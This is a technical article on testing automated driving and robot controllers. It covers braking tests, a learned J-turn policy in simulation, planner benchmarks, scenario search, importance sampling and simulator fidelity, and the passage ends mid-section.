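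In its only collision, the RAV4 braked at just 0.2 g on average and hit the target at 32 mph, although it stopped in the other four runs. The CR-V's collisions at 30 mph happened because it released its brakes about 2 m from the target. No stopping-distance formula predicts either failure, and five runs at each speed are too few to estimate how often such failures occur.

Most of the deaths happen at these higher speeds. In AAA's analysis of US crashes between two passenger vehicles from 2016 to 2020, roads with limits of 50 mph or more accounted for 72% of deaths in rear-end crashes and 25% of injuries. Roads with limits of 35 mph or less accounted for 9% of the deaths and 27% of the injuries. Speed limits are only a rough guide to how fast the cars were travelling.

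Averages from real traffic can hide differences between how well a system works at low speed and at high speed. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, and reports up to 52% fewer front-to-rear crashes in newer models with automatic braking. That is strong evidence that the systems work and are improving, but the same percentage could come from preventing many slow crashes and few fast ones. The US rule's no-contact tests at up to 62 mph would measure performance at higher speeds directly once they take effect.

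### A learned J-turn

Steering can avoid some crashes that braking cannot, so researchers also study extreme manoeuvres such as the J-turn. In a J-turn, a car accelerates in reverse, turns 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The tyres slide for much of the turn, so the manoeuvre tests a controller under high forces, where models are inaccurate.

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tests a learned policy called G-Maneuver. The policy produces a schedule rather than computing a new command at each moment. The schedule has five phases: accelerate in reverse, steer, counter-steer, accelerate forwards and brake. Its two most important thresholds are the reverse speed at which steering begins and how far the car has turned when counter-steering begins. Training adjusted the schedule to reduce the final heading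 error, collisions and jerk. Training used dry asphalt and a single starting condition, and the earlier work reported 90.11% success.

A run passed the new test only if the car turned between 170 and 190 degrees while the controller was active and had settled by the time the controller handed over. The car counted as settled if, for the last half second before the handover, it rotated at no more than 20 degrees per second and slid at an angle of no more than 15 degrees. Training had not scored whether the car settled.

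The researchers listed ways the manoeuvre could fail, asked which command would cause each failure, and chose conditions that would make that command more likely. They combined four reverse speeds, three turning thresholds, four kinds of weather and four waiting times before the start. They also varied the lighting and how long the simulation continued afterwards, which should not matter. This gave 1,152 trials in the driving simulator CARLA.

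The car completed the turn in 215 trials and was also settled in 195 of them, an acceptance rate of 16.9%. In 666 trials it turned too little, and in 299 of those it turned less than 30 degrees. Another 271 trials turned too far. Acceptance depended strongly on reverse speed:

| Reverse speed at which steering begins | Accepted, out of 288 | Turning thresholds that ever worked |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 42 (15%) | 75° only |
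| 10 m/s | 139 (48%) | 75°, 90° and 105° |
| 14 m/s | 12 (4%) | 75° only |
| 18 m/s | 2 (1%) | 75° only |

The two thresholds interact, so an engineer who tested them one at a time could reach the wrong conclusion. Delaying the counter-steer helped at 10 m/s but stopped the car from completing the turn at 6 m/s.

The starting state had an even stronger effect. When the manoeuvre began 0.5 seconds after the simulator placed the car on the road, no trial was accepted in any weather. With longer waits, 17% to 27% of trials were accepted. The acceptance rate was 20.1% in both clear and cloudy conditions, 22.6% in rain and 4.9% in fog. Lighting and the length of the run afterwards made almost no difference.

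### A score that favoured a failing setting

The simulator's built-in score was looser in one respect. It accepted a heading within 25 degrees of 180, measured over the whole run, including any movement after the controller handed over. It also required no flagged collisions. By this score, 156 runs succeeded, but only 80 of them passed the stricter test.

The built-in score ranked the combination of 18 m/s and 105 degrees best, with 54.2% success, but that combination never succeeded under the stricter test. The controller typically turned the car only to 158 degrees, and the car reached 180 only by coasting afterwards. A developer who chose settings by the built-in score would have picked the fastest approach tested, at which the controller never finished the manoeuvre.

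The looser heading rule only partly explains the ranking. The built-in score also rejected 73 good trials because resetting the scene had triggered false collision flags. The best combination under the stricter test had 54 accepted trials, barely more than the 52 that the built-in score gave the failing combination. Without the false flags, a working combination might have ranked first, but the built-in score would still have counted more than half of the failing combination's trials as successes.

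### Finding the failures with fewer trials

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also asked whether a search could find the working region without running all 1,152 trials. The search starts with extreme combinations, such as the highest speed with the shortest wait. When one end of a range passes and the other fails, it tests the point halfway between them and repeats until it locates the change from pass to fail. It then tries some central points and tests the neighbours of every accepted point.

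When replayed on the recorded results, the search stopped after 631 trials, 55% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 accepted trials. The 14 it missed were all the accepted trials at 14 and 18 m/s. It had sampled both combinations that contained them, but every trial it tried there failed. Missing a few settings that occasionally work is a fairly harmless error for a safety test, but the search could miss a small region of failure inside a large safe one in the same way, which would be much more serious.

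The saving looks smaller compared with a simpler approach. Lighting and the length of the run afterwards barely affected the results, so an engineer who found this out early could have dropped both and tested 192 combinations. The search did usefully show that testing can score 100% on one common coverage measure, by trying every value of every parameter, and still miss 7% of the boundary between success and failure.

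### What 16.9% means

Two of the grid's dimensions are the policy's own thresholds. Moving them away from their trained values tests other schedules, which the trained policy might never use. The drop from 90.11% to 16.9% is therefore useful as a measure of how sensitive the schedule is, but it does not estimate how often the controller would fail on a road, because a carmaker would not choose among the twelve combinations at random.

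According to the published counts, the test accepted only 14 trials in fog and none that started after 0.5 seconds. Excluding both groups leaves 162 trials at 10 m/s, of which the test accepted between 125 and 139, or 77% to 86%. This is not far below the success rate reported after training, so most of the apparent collapse comes from the number of grid points outside the region where this kind of schedule works. If the grid had contained only the 10 m/s setting, with all its weather and waiting times, the headline figure would have been 48%.

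The car was already rolling at 0.49 m/s when the fog trials began, so the researchers could not tell whether fog or the initial speed caused the failures. The number of trials also overstates the evidence, because the researchers ran each of the 192 combinations six times, with changes in lighting and running time that had almost no effect.

The researchers compared the simulator with two J-turns by a real Mini Cooper in an empty car park. They chose a low reverse speed, at which the simulation predicted the manoeuvre could succeed safely.

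| Quantity | First real run | Second real run | Average of accepted simulated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak rate of rotation | 40°/s | 128°/s | 150°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.55 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.6° | 1.9° | 0.25° |

The simulated accelerations are impossible because tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.9 can supply at most 8.8 m/s², about half the simulated average. In a group of runs under the original training conditions, the peak reached about 4.9 g. A car that corners harder should lean more, but the simulated car leaned about a tenth as much as the real one. The researchers suspect the simulated suspension is too stiff.

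That casts doubt on their most striking finding. They think the trials with a short wait failed while the car was still settling on its suspension, so the effect depends on the part of the simulator that looks least reliable. The results in rain are doubtful for a similar reason. If the simulated tyres can exceed their grip, acceptance in rain is weak evidence of how a controller would behave on a slippery road.

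Chandra Shekar and colleagues conclude that geometric quantities, such as heading change and sliding angle, carry over from simulation to the real car, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. They averaged only accepted trials, which by definition had turned within 10 degrees of 180. They also calculated the real car's sliding angle from its heading, assuming it kept moving in a straight line. Under that assumption, the sliding angle passes through 90 degrees in any half-turn, so close agreement with the simulated peak of about 85 was almost guaranteed. The two runs do show that a real car can complete the manoeuvre at about 6 m/s.

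The slow runs are little evidence of how a controller handles faster turns. The real car peaked at 5.6 m/s, compared with 12.8 m/s in the simulated runs under training conditions, which had five times the energy. The simulated car also rotated at up to 208 degrees per second. At that rate it turns through the whole 10-degree tolerance in 0.05 seconds, compared with 0.25 seconds at 40 degrees per second. A controller that switches phases 0.1 seconds late could therefore pass every slow run and fail every fast one.

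Several of the study's conclusions don't depend on the 16.9%. A high score from one starting condition did not establish how the schedule would behave under other conditions. The stricter test exposed a setting that only appeared to work, and changing the thresholds together revealed an interaction that testing them separately would have missed. Only measurements on a real car revealed the simulator's faults. The failures in simulation at 14 and 18 m/s are a good reason to test a real car at those speeds, but they can't be used to predict how often it would fail.

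### Fast drones

Small drones show the same problem in measured flights. In *NeuroBEM* (2021), Leonard Bauersfeld, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues modelled a quadrotor from flights at up to 65 km/h in a large motion-capture hall. At high speed, aerodynamic effects that were insignificant at low speed became the largest source of error in the usual models.

Slow flights don't reveal this kind of error. As a rough example, suppose the air drag on a 1 kg drone is 0.2 N at 5 m/s and grows with the square of speed. If the model leaves out drag, its error at 5 m/s is 2% of the drone's weight, which feedback easily corrects. At 20 m/s the drag is 3.2 N, a third of the weight, and the controller needs that much extra thrust to counter a force the model leaves out.

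Bauersfeld and colleagues combined a physical model of the rotors with a network that learned the remaining error. The combined model halved prediction errors compared with existing models and generalised better to new flights than a network without the physics. The study measured how well a model predicts forces and did not measure how often a learned controller crashes. But every proof, filter and simulation relies on such a model. If engineers have checked the model only in slow flight, it may be badly wrong where the drone has least thrust to spare.

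### What engineers can extrapolate

A test at low speed supports a claim about behaviour at high speed when a known law connects the two and nothing in the closed loop changes between the two speeds. Some quantities meet this condition much better than others.

| Quantity | Change when speed doubles | What can break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | Four times | Nothing at these speeds |
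| Distance covered during a delay | Twice | A delay that itself changes |
| Braking distance | Four times | Hot brakes, a bend, less grip |
| Force when a robot arm touches a person | Twice | Tissue that no longer compresses like a spring |
| Sideways force needed on a given bend | Four times | Tyres that reach their limit |
| When the network detects an obstacle and brakes | No general rule | Needs testing at full speed |
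| Whether the car recovers from a slide | No general rule | Needs testing at full force |

The rules let an engineer reject a controller with simple arithmetic. If the car already uses 0.82 g to stop from 30 mph, it has to start braking much earlier at 40 mph. The arithmetic can't establish that it will, so the tester needs to measure when it brakes at the higher speed.

Testers can reproduce some high-energy conditions at lower energy. A car at 15 m/s on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.225 needs 51 m to stop, the same as a car at 30 m/s on dry asphalt, and it pushes the tyres to their limit with a quarter of the energy. This is a reasonable way to examine sliding. But a half-second delay adds only 7.5 m to the stopping distance instead of 15 m, the brakes stay cool, and a lorry ahead grows more slowly in the camera image. Testing these effects at full speed requires a fast approach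 to a soft target.

When failure at full speed would be dangerous, testers can raise the speed in steps and predict each result before running the test. They would record when braking starts, the peak force and the remaining reserve, and go faster only while the measurements match the predictions. In the 40 mph test, the Equinox hit the target more than 5 mph faster than the scaling rule predicted, a sign that the rule had left something out and should not be used for 50 mph. The J-turn researchers could likewise raise the real car's reverse speed gradually from 6 m/s in a large, empty car park.

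## Testing with scenarios that react and adapt

When the test raises the car's speed in steps, the lorry stays parked. On a road, other drivers move, and what they do depends partly on what the car does. Scenario-based tests include these reactions but need more computing than a fixed list of cases, so they are worth using only if the reactions change whether a controller passes.

### What recorded data hides

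Suppose an engineer plays a recorded drive to a lane-keeping network. In every frame, its steering would put the car 1 cm too far left a tenth of a second later. But the next frame comes from the recording, where the human driver is in the middle of the lane, so the error never exceeds 1 cm. In closed loop, the next image shows the lane from 1 cm off centre. If $e_k$ is the offset in centimetres after $k$ steps, then

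$$e_{k+1} = a\,e_k + 1,$$

where $a$ describes how the network responds to its own error.

| Response to an existing offset | $a$ | Result in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a fifth of it at each step | 0.8 | Settles 5 cm off centre |
| Ignores it | 1 | 1 m off centre after 10 s |
| Mistakes it for the start of a bend and adds to it | 1.05 | 1 m off centre after 3.7 s |

All three networks get the same result on the recording, because every frame restarts the car at an offset of zero. The recording measures the 1 cm and contains no information about $a$.

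Researchers found this pattern in driving planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. *NuPlan* (2021) defines three tests. In open loop, the planner only proposes a path, and the score depends on how closely it matches the human's. In closed loop, the planner drives, while the other vehicles either replay their recorded paths or react. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, scored planners out of 100 on all three:

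| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (small network) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (network) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (network) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (car-following rule) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules that simulate several options) | 42 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open had no information about other vehicles. It extended the car's recent motion along the route, which matches a human path well until that motion includes the planner's own errors. In one scenario it veered off the road. The IDM planner stayed on the road in the same scenario, but it chose a different lane from the human, which lowered its open-loop score.

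These results are out of date as a comparison of rules with learning. A planner trained by reinforcement learning, described in *CaRL* (2025), scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic, just behind PDM-Closed. The difference between testing with replayed traffic and testing with reactive traffic has lasted longer.

### Models that cannot turn

Developers now compare driving networks mostly on NAVSIM. Each network plans four seconds of driving from one recorded moment, and NAVSIM checks the plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. The NAVSIM score predicts closed-loop results much better than the plan's distance from the human path does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. The rank correlation between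 NAVSIM scores and Bench2Drive results was 0.90 across eight methods. For distance from the human path, it was −0.36 across seven methods, which could easily be chance.

A newer version of NAVSIM adds a second stage, in which the planner makes another plan from each of a set of camera views rendered around the place the human driver reached after four seconds. Views near where the first plan ended get more weight. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), the correlation between NAVSIM scores and closed-loop scores across 83 planners was 0.89 with two stages and 0.83 with one.

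But a test can rank planners well without showing that any of them can drive. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 269 ordinary turns at junctions from three closed-loop simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings. The table gives NAVSIM scores out of 100 and the percentage of turns passed in each simulator.

| Model | NAVSIM, second version | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
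| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Replay of the human drive | 94.5 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

These four models' plans succeeded on 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's own turns, under a stricter rule than Gao and colleagues used in closed-loop testing. Traffic was rarely the problem, since in nine of ten failed turns the car hit no other vehicle.

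To find the cause, the researchers then turned the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry, in the direction that each model handled worse. This made three models fail 22 of 88 turns that they otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. They also took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan by the car's current heading error, typically a degree or two. This made 36 of the turns succeed, while rotating by the same angle in a random direction made three succeed. So for these models, about half of the failures tested came from correcting a small heading error too little, which is the quantity $a$ in the lane-keeping example.

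The pass rates also depend on components outside the network. When Gao and colleagues changed the software that converts plans into steering on Odyssey, one model passed half as many turns. The exact percentages are therefore fragile, but it's hard to see how this dependence could explain a drop from about 90% to 9%.

### When the loop is not really closed

Bench2Drive's standard software sometimes discarded a driving network's steering and aimed the car at the next point on the route instead. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, turned this off and re-ran two well-known networks, UniAD and VAD, on ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's went from 52.4 to 52.5. For comparison, they also tested a car programmed to ignore its cameras and drive towards the route points at 5 m/s, which scored 48.6.

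Ten routes is a small sample, and Wang and colleagues found that scores vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model, so the scores of 48.6 and 53.4 are barely distinguishable. UniAD's score fell by far more than that. The software had been correcting UniAD's errors before they could grow, so the test did not show how errors build up, which closed-loop testing is supposed to reveal.

The benchmark's comfort score had a different fault. It counted the seconds in which the ride was comfortable, and that included every second the car was stationary. Across eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary.

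### Traffic that responds

Replayed traffic is realistic only while the car being tested behaves like the human driver in the recording. If it slows down earlier, the replayed car behind drives into it. *DriveE2E* (2025) accepts this limitation because replay provides real trajectories and repeatable runs. Most reactive tests use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that accelerates each vehicle towards a target speed unless it gets too close to the one ahead. IDM vehicles don't respond to vehicles alongside them and never change lanes. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that IDM traffic may favour planners built on the same formula.

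Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the formula with a network trained on recorded traffic. On nuPlan's hard scenarios, the scores changed as follows:

| Planner | Traffic driven by IDM | Traffic driven by a network |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (network) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (network) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Replay of the human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 |

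The rule-based planner fell from first to last of the three. The human drive also scored 17 points higher, which suggests that IDM traffic had been penalising normal driving. However, the new traffic could favour the networks under test, because the networks that drive it learned from similar recordings. Neither column shows which planner is safer, and a certificate based on reactive tests has to specify the traffic model, just as it specifies the friction coefficient.

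### From a sentence to a run

A tester builds a scenario in three steps, which Till Menzel, Gerrit Bagschik and Markus Maurer named functional, logical and concrete scenarios in 2018. For a cut-in:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation in words | A slower car moves from the next lane into the gap ahead |
| Parameter ranges | Tested car 20–30 m/s; other car 5–20 m/s slower; gap 5–60 m; lane change lasting 2–6 s; other car then brakes at 0–4 m/s² |
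| One concrete run | 30 m/s; 10 m/s slower; 15 m; 3 s; 2 m/s² |

The tester must also decide what starts each event. If the other car changes lanes ten seconds into the run, a cautious controller that has dropped back by then faces an easy test. Starting the lane change when the gap reaches 15 m gives every controller the same problem. The tester then sets a rule for how the other driver reacts, for example by abandoning the lane change if the tested car speeds up to close the gap.

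Small changes to the parameters can decide the outcome. Suppose the braking network responds 0.5 seconds after the other car enters the lane and then brakes at 6 m/s². With a closing speed of 10 m/s, avoiding a crash takes a gap of 13.3 m if the other car holds its speed, so 15 m is enough. If the other car brakes at 2 m/s² as it enters, the required gap is 20.4 m, and with a gap of 15 m the cars collide at a closing speed of 6.6 m/s.

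Testers have to choose which scenarios to run because there are soon too many to try them all. Ten values for each of the five parameters give 100,000 runs. Adding friction, rain, the angle of the sun, the curve of the road and the car's load makes ten parameters and ten billion runs, which would take 317 years at one per second. Even these runs reduce the other driver's behaviour to a few numbers fixed at the start. If eight surrounding vehicles each choose from 33 manoeuvres every tenth of a second, there are 1.4 trillion combinations at each step.

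### Sampling by real-world frequency

The simplest method imitates the road. The tester

1. fits a probability distribution $P$ to recorded driving, including how often cut-ins happen and at what speeds and gaps;
2. draws runs at random from $P$;
3. runs the controller in each and counts the failures;
4. divides the number of failures by the number of runs.

The result is an estimate of the failure rate in use, which a fixed list of cases cannot give. It is only as good as $P$ and the simulator. Its drawback is cost, because nearly all of the runs are uneventful. If the true failure rate is $p$, the relative standard error after $n$ runs is

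$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

Estimating the rate of a one-in-a-million failure with 10% error takes about 100 million runs, about 100 of which would fail.

### Searching for failures

Falsification drops the attempt to imitate the road and looks for any run that breaks the requirement. It needs a graded score, such as the robustness score from signal temporal logic or simply the smallest gap during the run. The tester starts anywhere in the parameter ranges, changes one or more parameters, keeps the change if the score gets worse, and repeats until the score falls below zero or the budget runs out. For the cut-in, a search might go like this:

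| Run | Gap at cut-in | Other car's braking | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 m | none | 16.7 m |
| Try more braking | 30 m | 2 m/s² | 9.6 m |
| Try a shorter gap | 20 m | none | 6.7 m |
| Keep the shorter gap, add braking | 20 m | 2 m/s² | crash |

The search finds a crash in four runs. A simple search like this can get stuck at a near miss where every small change makes the scenario safer, so practical tools restart from several places or sometimes accept one of those safer changes. The J-turn researchers used a related method to search for the boundary between success and failure.

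Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of any failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it in 2015 for ACAS X, the family of aircraft systems to which ACAS Xu belongs, and Kochenderfer's group later applied it to a car approaching pedestrians. A second learner controls the surroundings. At each step it picks a disturbance $u_k$, such as a pedestrian's change of pace or a sensor error, and tries to find

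$$\max_{u_0,\dots,u_T} \sum_k \log P(u_k \mid s_k) \quad \text{such that the run ends in a failure,}$$

where $s_k$ is the state of the scene. In practice, the learner receives the logarithm of each disturbance's probability as a reward, plus a penalty at the end if there was no failure. The penalty grows with the distance by which the vehicles missed each other, which guides the learner towards a collision before it has found one.

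Suppose one crash requires a single event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another requires three events, each with a probability of 1 in 50. The log probabilities sum to −6.9 for the first crash and −11.7 for the second, so the learner ranks the first higher. Each event in the second crash is more likely than the single event in the first, but the probability of all three is only 1 in 125,000.

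### Sampling failures more often, then correcting for it

Importance sampling combines a search's efficiency with an estimate of the failure rate. The tester draws runs from a distribution $q$ that makes dangerous events more common than on the road, and then counts each failure for less than one:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,W(x_i), \qquad W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}.$$

$F(x_i)$ is 1 if run $x_i$ ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a driver cuts in at a given moment with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tester raises this to 1 in 10. A run with the cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, and a run without it gets 0.9999/0.9, or 1.11. When a run contains many such decisions, its weight is the product of their ratios. The estimate equals the true rate on average if every failure that can happen on the road has some chance of happening under $q$.

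Consider the one-in-a-million failure again. In an ideal case, the tester raises its probability to one in ten, and every failure has the same weight, 0.00001. The relative error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.1}{0.1\,n}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt n},$$

which reaches 10% after 900 runs instead of 100 million. About 90 of them fail, and $90 \times 0.00001 / 900$ gives one in a million.

Real weights vary, and a poorly chosen $q$ can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose that half of the real failures come from cut-ins and half from objects falling off lorries. The tester raises the rate of cut-in failures to one in ten runs, but that of falling-object failures to only one in 100,000. In 900 runs, there is a 99% chance that no falling object causes a failure. The estimate is then about half the true rate, and its reported error is small, so the results give no sign that it is wrong. In the remaining 1%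 of test campaigns, a single falling-object failure has a weight of 0.05 and makes the estimate more than 50 times the true rate. Although the method is right on average over all campaigns, a developer who runs only one will get an estimate that is either too low or far too high.

### Training the traffic to test the car

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to choose $q$. The surrounding vehicles normally behave as in recorded traffic. At each moment, a formula picks the vehicle most able to cause a crash and its most dangerous manoeuvre, and the network sets the probability that the vehicle makes that manoeuvre. Training rewards the network for reducing the variance of the final estimate.

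Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on a related task, in which the network only had to cause crashes, because almost every moment of driving is harmless and gives the network nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore deleted the harmless moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps, and joined up the rest. The network then learned to cause crashes.

They compared their method with plain sampling, counting the runs each needed before the estimated crash rate was accurate to within 30%:

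| Setting | Plain runs | Runs with trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

To check the simulated results directly, the researchers also did 234 million plain runs on the 400 m motorway, which gave a crash rate of 1.58 in ten million. With the trained traffic, the car crashed in about 3 runs in 1,000, and the weighted crash rate agreed with the rate from the plain runs. Because the weights were unequal, the method needed more runs. With equal weights, a raw crash rate of about 3 in 1,000 would have needed only about 9,300 runs for the same accuracy, roughly a tenth of what the method used.

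On the tracks, a real Lincoln drove among virtual vehicles that its software treated as real. Driving 25 million laps of a 4 km track for comparison isn't feasible, so the larger ratios are calculated. They are plausible, but the figure of about 2,000 has better support.

The method estimates how often a car crashes because of what other vehicles do. Feng and colleagues list six layers of a driving scenario: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. Their study covers only road geometry and moving objects, so it leaves out conditions such as fog. The weights are also correct only if the model of normal traffic is right. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model's drivers, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes is about half the true rate.

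*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to an environment that adapts during testing. Newer photorealistic benchmarks include aggressive traffic but report unweighted scores. For example, HUGSIM inserts vehicles in 81% of its scenarios and steers one of them at the tested car in a quarter of its scenarios. Gao and colleagues also cite NavSafe-∞, a 2026 benchmark with 28 kinds of safety-critical event, in which the best of 20 learned controllers handled 62% of cases and a rule-based planner handled 81%. These figures can be used to compare how well controllers handle the listed events, but without weights they are not crash rates.

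### Measuring what testing has covered

Coverage measures how much of a declared space of conditions testing has explored. Regulators ask for it, but the same runs can have very different coverage depending on what the tester counts.

| Measure | What counts as 100% | What can remain unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | At least one run of every listed situation | Situations missing from the list |
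| Single values | Every value of every parameter appears in some run | Failures that need two particular values together |
| Pairs of values | Every pair of values appears in some run | Failures that need three |
| Cells | At least one run in every cell of a grid | Failures between the tested points |
| Neighbourhoods | Every point lies within a set distance of some run | Failure regions narrower than that distance |
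| Share of real driving | The tested cells include all recorded driving | Events too rare to appear in the recordings |

If a scenario has ten parameters with ten values each, ten well-chosen runs cover every value, a few hundred cover every pair of values, and ten billion cover every combination. Tests that cover every pair can still miss a crash that happens only when the gap is short, the other car brakes and the road is wet, because they may never combine all three conditions.

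Weighting coverage by real driving seems more sensible because it shows which gaps matter most, but testing can still miss rare failures. If the tested cells account for 99.99% of real cut-ins, the untested cells account for 100 in every million, and a failure that happens once in a million cut-ins could easily be among them.

All these measures describe conditions the tester chose, but in closed loop the controller's own behaviour determines much of what it meets. Gao and colleagues tested each turn on HUGSIM from eight slightly different starts. Five of the models had mixed results, each passing from some starts and failing from others on 23% to 41% of the turns. Ten metres before the junction, four in five starts had a heading within 2 degrees of the successful ones, yet two in five of those failed. A grid with cells 4 degrees wide would put successes and failures in the same cell, and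 one run per cell would show only one outcome. Testers can make a coverage figure more informative by adding runs where neighbouring results differ, instead of spreading them evenly.

### How likely is the crash that a search found?

A search that finds a crash at a gap of 20 m does not show whether such a crash happens every week or once a century. A developer who has found a hundred failures but has time to fix only ten therefore can't rank them by risk. Adaptive stress testing helps by reporting the probability of the sequence it found, but many similar sequences may lead to the same crash, so the total risk can be much higher. It is better to use the search to find dangerous regions, then use importance sampling to estimate how often real traffic enters them and crashes.

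Testers can refute some claims without estimating a probability. For example, one valid counterexample refutes a certificate's claim that the car never hits a vehicle that cuts in within the listed ranges.

A search that finds no crash is harder to interpret than one that finds a crash. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only when testers draw the runs at random. A search chooses its runs, so finding no crash in 300 of them gives no such bound, even though they were probably more dangerous than random runs. Testers can check the search by running it on a controller with a planted fault and seeing whether it finds the fault.

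### Unrealistic opponents

An opponent trained to cause crashes may do things that no driver would. In one example from Feng and colleagues, three vehicles worked together to surround the tested car until it crashed. Training a controller to avoid such crashes can make it drive worse if it learns to brake whenever a car draws alongside.

Importance sampling handles part of this problem automatically. If the traffic model gives a manoeuvre zero probability, any crash caused by that manoeuvre gets zero weight in the estimate. Crashes caused by very rare manoeuvres get very little weight. This protection again depends on the traffic model, which may be least accurate for rare behaviour because it is based on so few examples of it.

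For searches without weights, testers can ask whether a good driver would have avoided the crash, as UNECE does for automated lane keeping. The toolbox released with *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar scenarios in CARLA, runs an expert program to confirm that each new scenario can be solved. The program has simulator data that a camera cannot supply, so it can rule out impossible scenarios but may let through some that no driver relying on sight could handle.

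A replayed human drive is a poor substitute for either check, because a recording doesn't brake when another vehicle steers at it. On HUGSIM, it scores 0.88 out of 1 without the inserted vehicles and 0.15 with them. The drop shows how much the inserted vehicles affect the score, but it is little evidence of whether an alert driver could have avoided them.

### When the scenarios become another fixed test

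Once testers save and publish the scenarios they have generated, developers can tune to them as they can to any fixed test. Benchmarks in CARLA often reuse scenarios from training. Fail2Drive tested seven driving models on 17 new types of scenario, and success rates fell by 22.8% on average.

Tests in reconstructed streets show signs of the same problem. Five of the models that Gao and colleagues tested had a "home" simulator, on which their developers trained them or reported results. On average, these models passed 64% of the turns at home and 36% elsewhere. Some had never trained on the home scenes, but their developers may have kept the versions that scored best there. Differences in cameras and route information between simulators may also explain part of the gap.

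Training can fix the failures a test has found without fixing the underlying weakness. Gao and colleagues took a lane-keeping model that passed 19% of turns in the AlpaSim simulator and trained it first on recorded driving, then on situations its own driving led to. Its pass rate rose to 76%, and it also improved on two simulators where it had not trained, from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM. They then pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained it to recover. It handled 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without them. But it completed no more ordinary turns than that version on any of the three simulators, and fewer on HUGSIM.

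A developer who re-runs only the failures from the last search would have called that a success. Testers can avoid this mistake by repeating the search from scratch after each round of training. They can also keep whole types of scenario secret from developers, since new values in a known scenario are easier to prepare for than a new scenario.

Fresh searches make it hard for regulators to compare manufacturers, because each controller faces different runs, and one may crash more often only because its search was better at finding crashes. Weighted estimates avoid this problem. If all manufacturers use the same model of normal traffic $P$, each can have its own $q$, aimed at its own controller's weaknesses, and every result still estimates the crash rate under $P$. The regulator can then publish $P$ and the permitted crash rate without publishing any test cases.

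## Whether simulated results carry over to the physical system

Engineers can run millions of weighted scenarios only in a simulator, so the resulting crash rate describes a simulated car. Before they can put that rate in a certificate, they have to show how closely the simulated car resembles the real one.

### Where simulators go wrong

Contact is hard to simulate because a simulator moves everything in small time steps. A robot finger travelling at 0.1 m/s covers 1 mm in a 10-millisecond step, so it can be almost 1 mm inside an object before the simulator detects contact. An error that size hardly affects picking up a bowl, but it can affect whether a part slides into a slot with half a millimetre to spare. Tyres are also hard to model once they slide, and the simulator in the J-turn study gave them about twice the force that real tyres can supply.

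Real cameras blur fast movement, and many record an image row by row. If recording an image takes 20 milliseconds, a car at 30 m/s moves 0.6 m between the first row and the last. Matt Daley of the simulation company rFpro explains in the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that reproducing such effects means giving up real-time simulation. Engineers then can't connect the car's actual braking computer to the simulator, because that computer runs in real time.

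Many simulators pause the scene while the network computes its next command. A real car at 30 m/s travels 3 m if that computation takes a tenth of a second. The other drivers are also simulated by a model, and replacing that model changed the planners' ranking in the nuPlan-R study.

### Why a search finds the simulator's faults

A search for failures selects the runs with the lowest simulated margin. A run's margin can be low because the controller did badly or because the simulator underestimated the margin, and the search tends to select both kinds of run.

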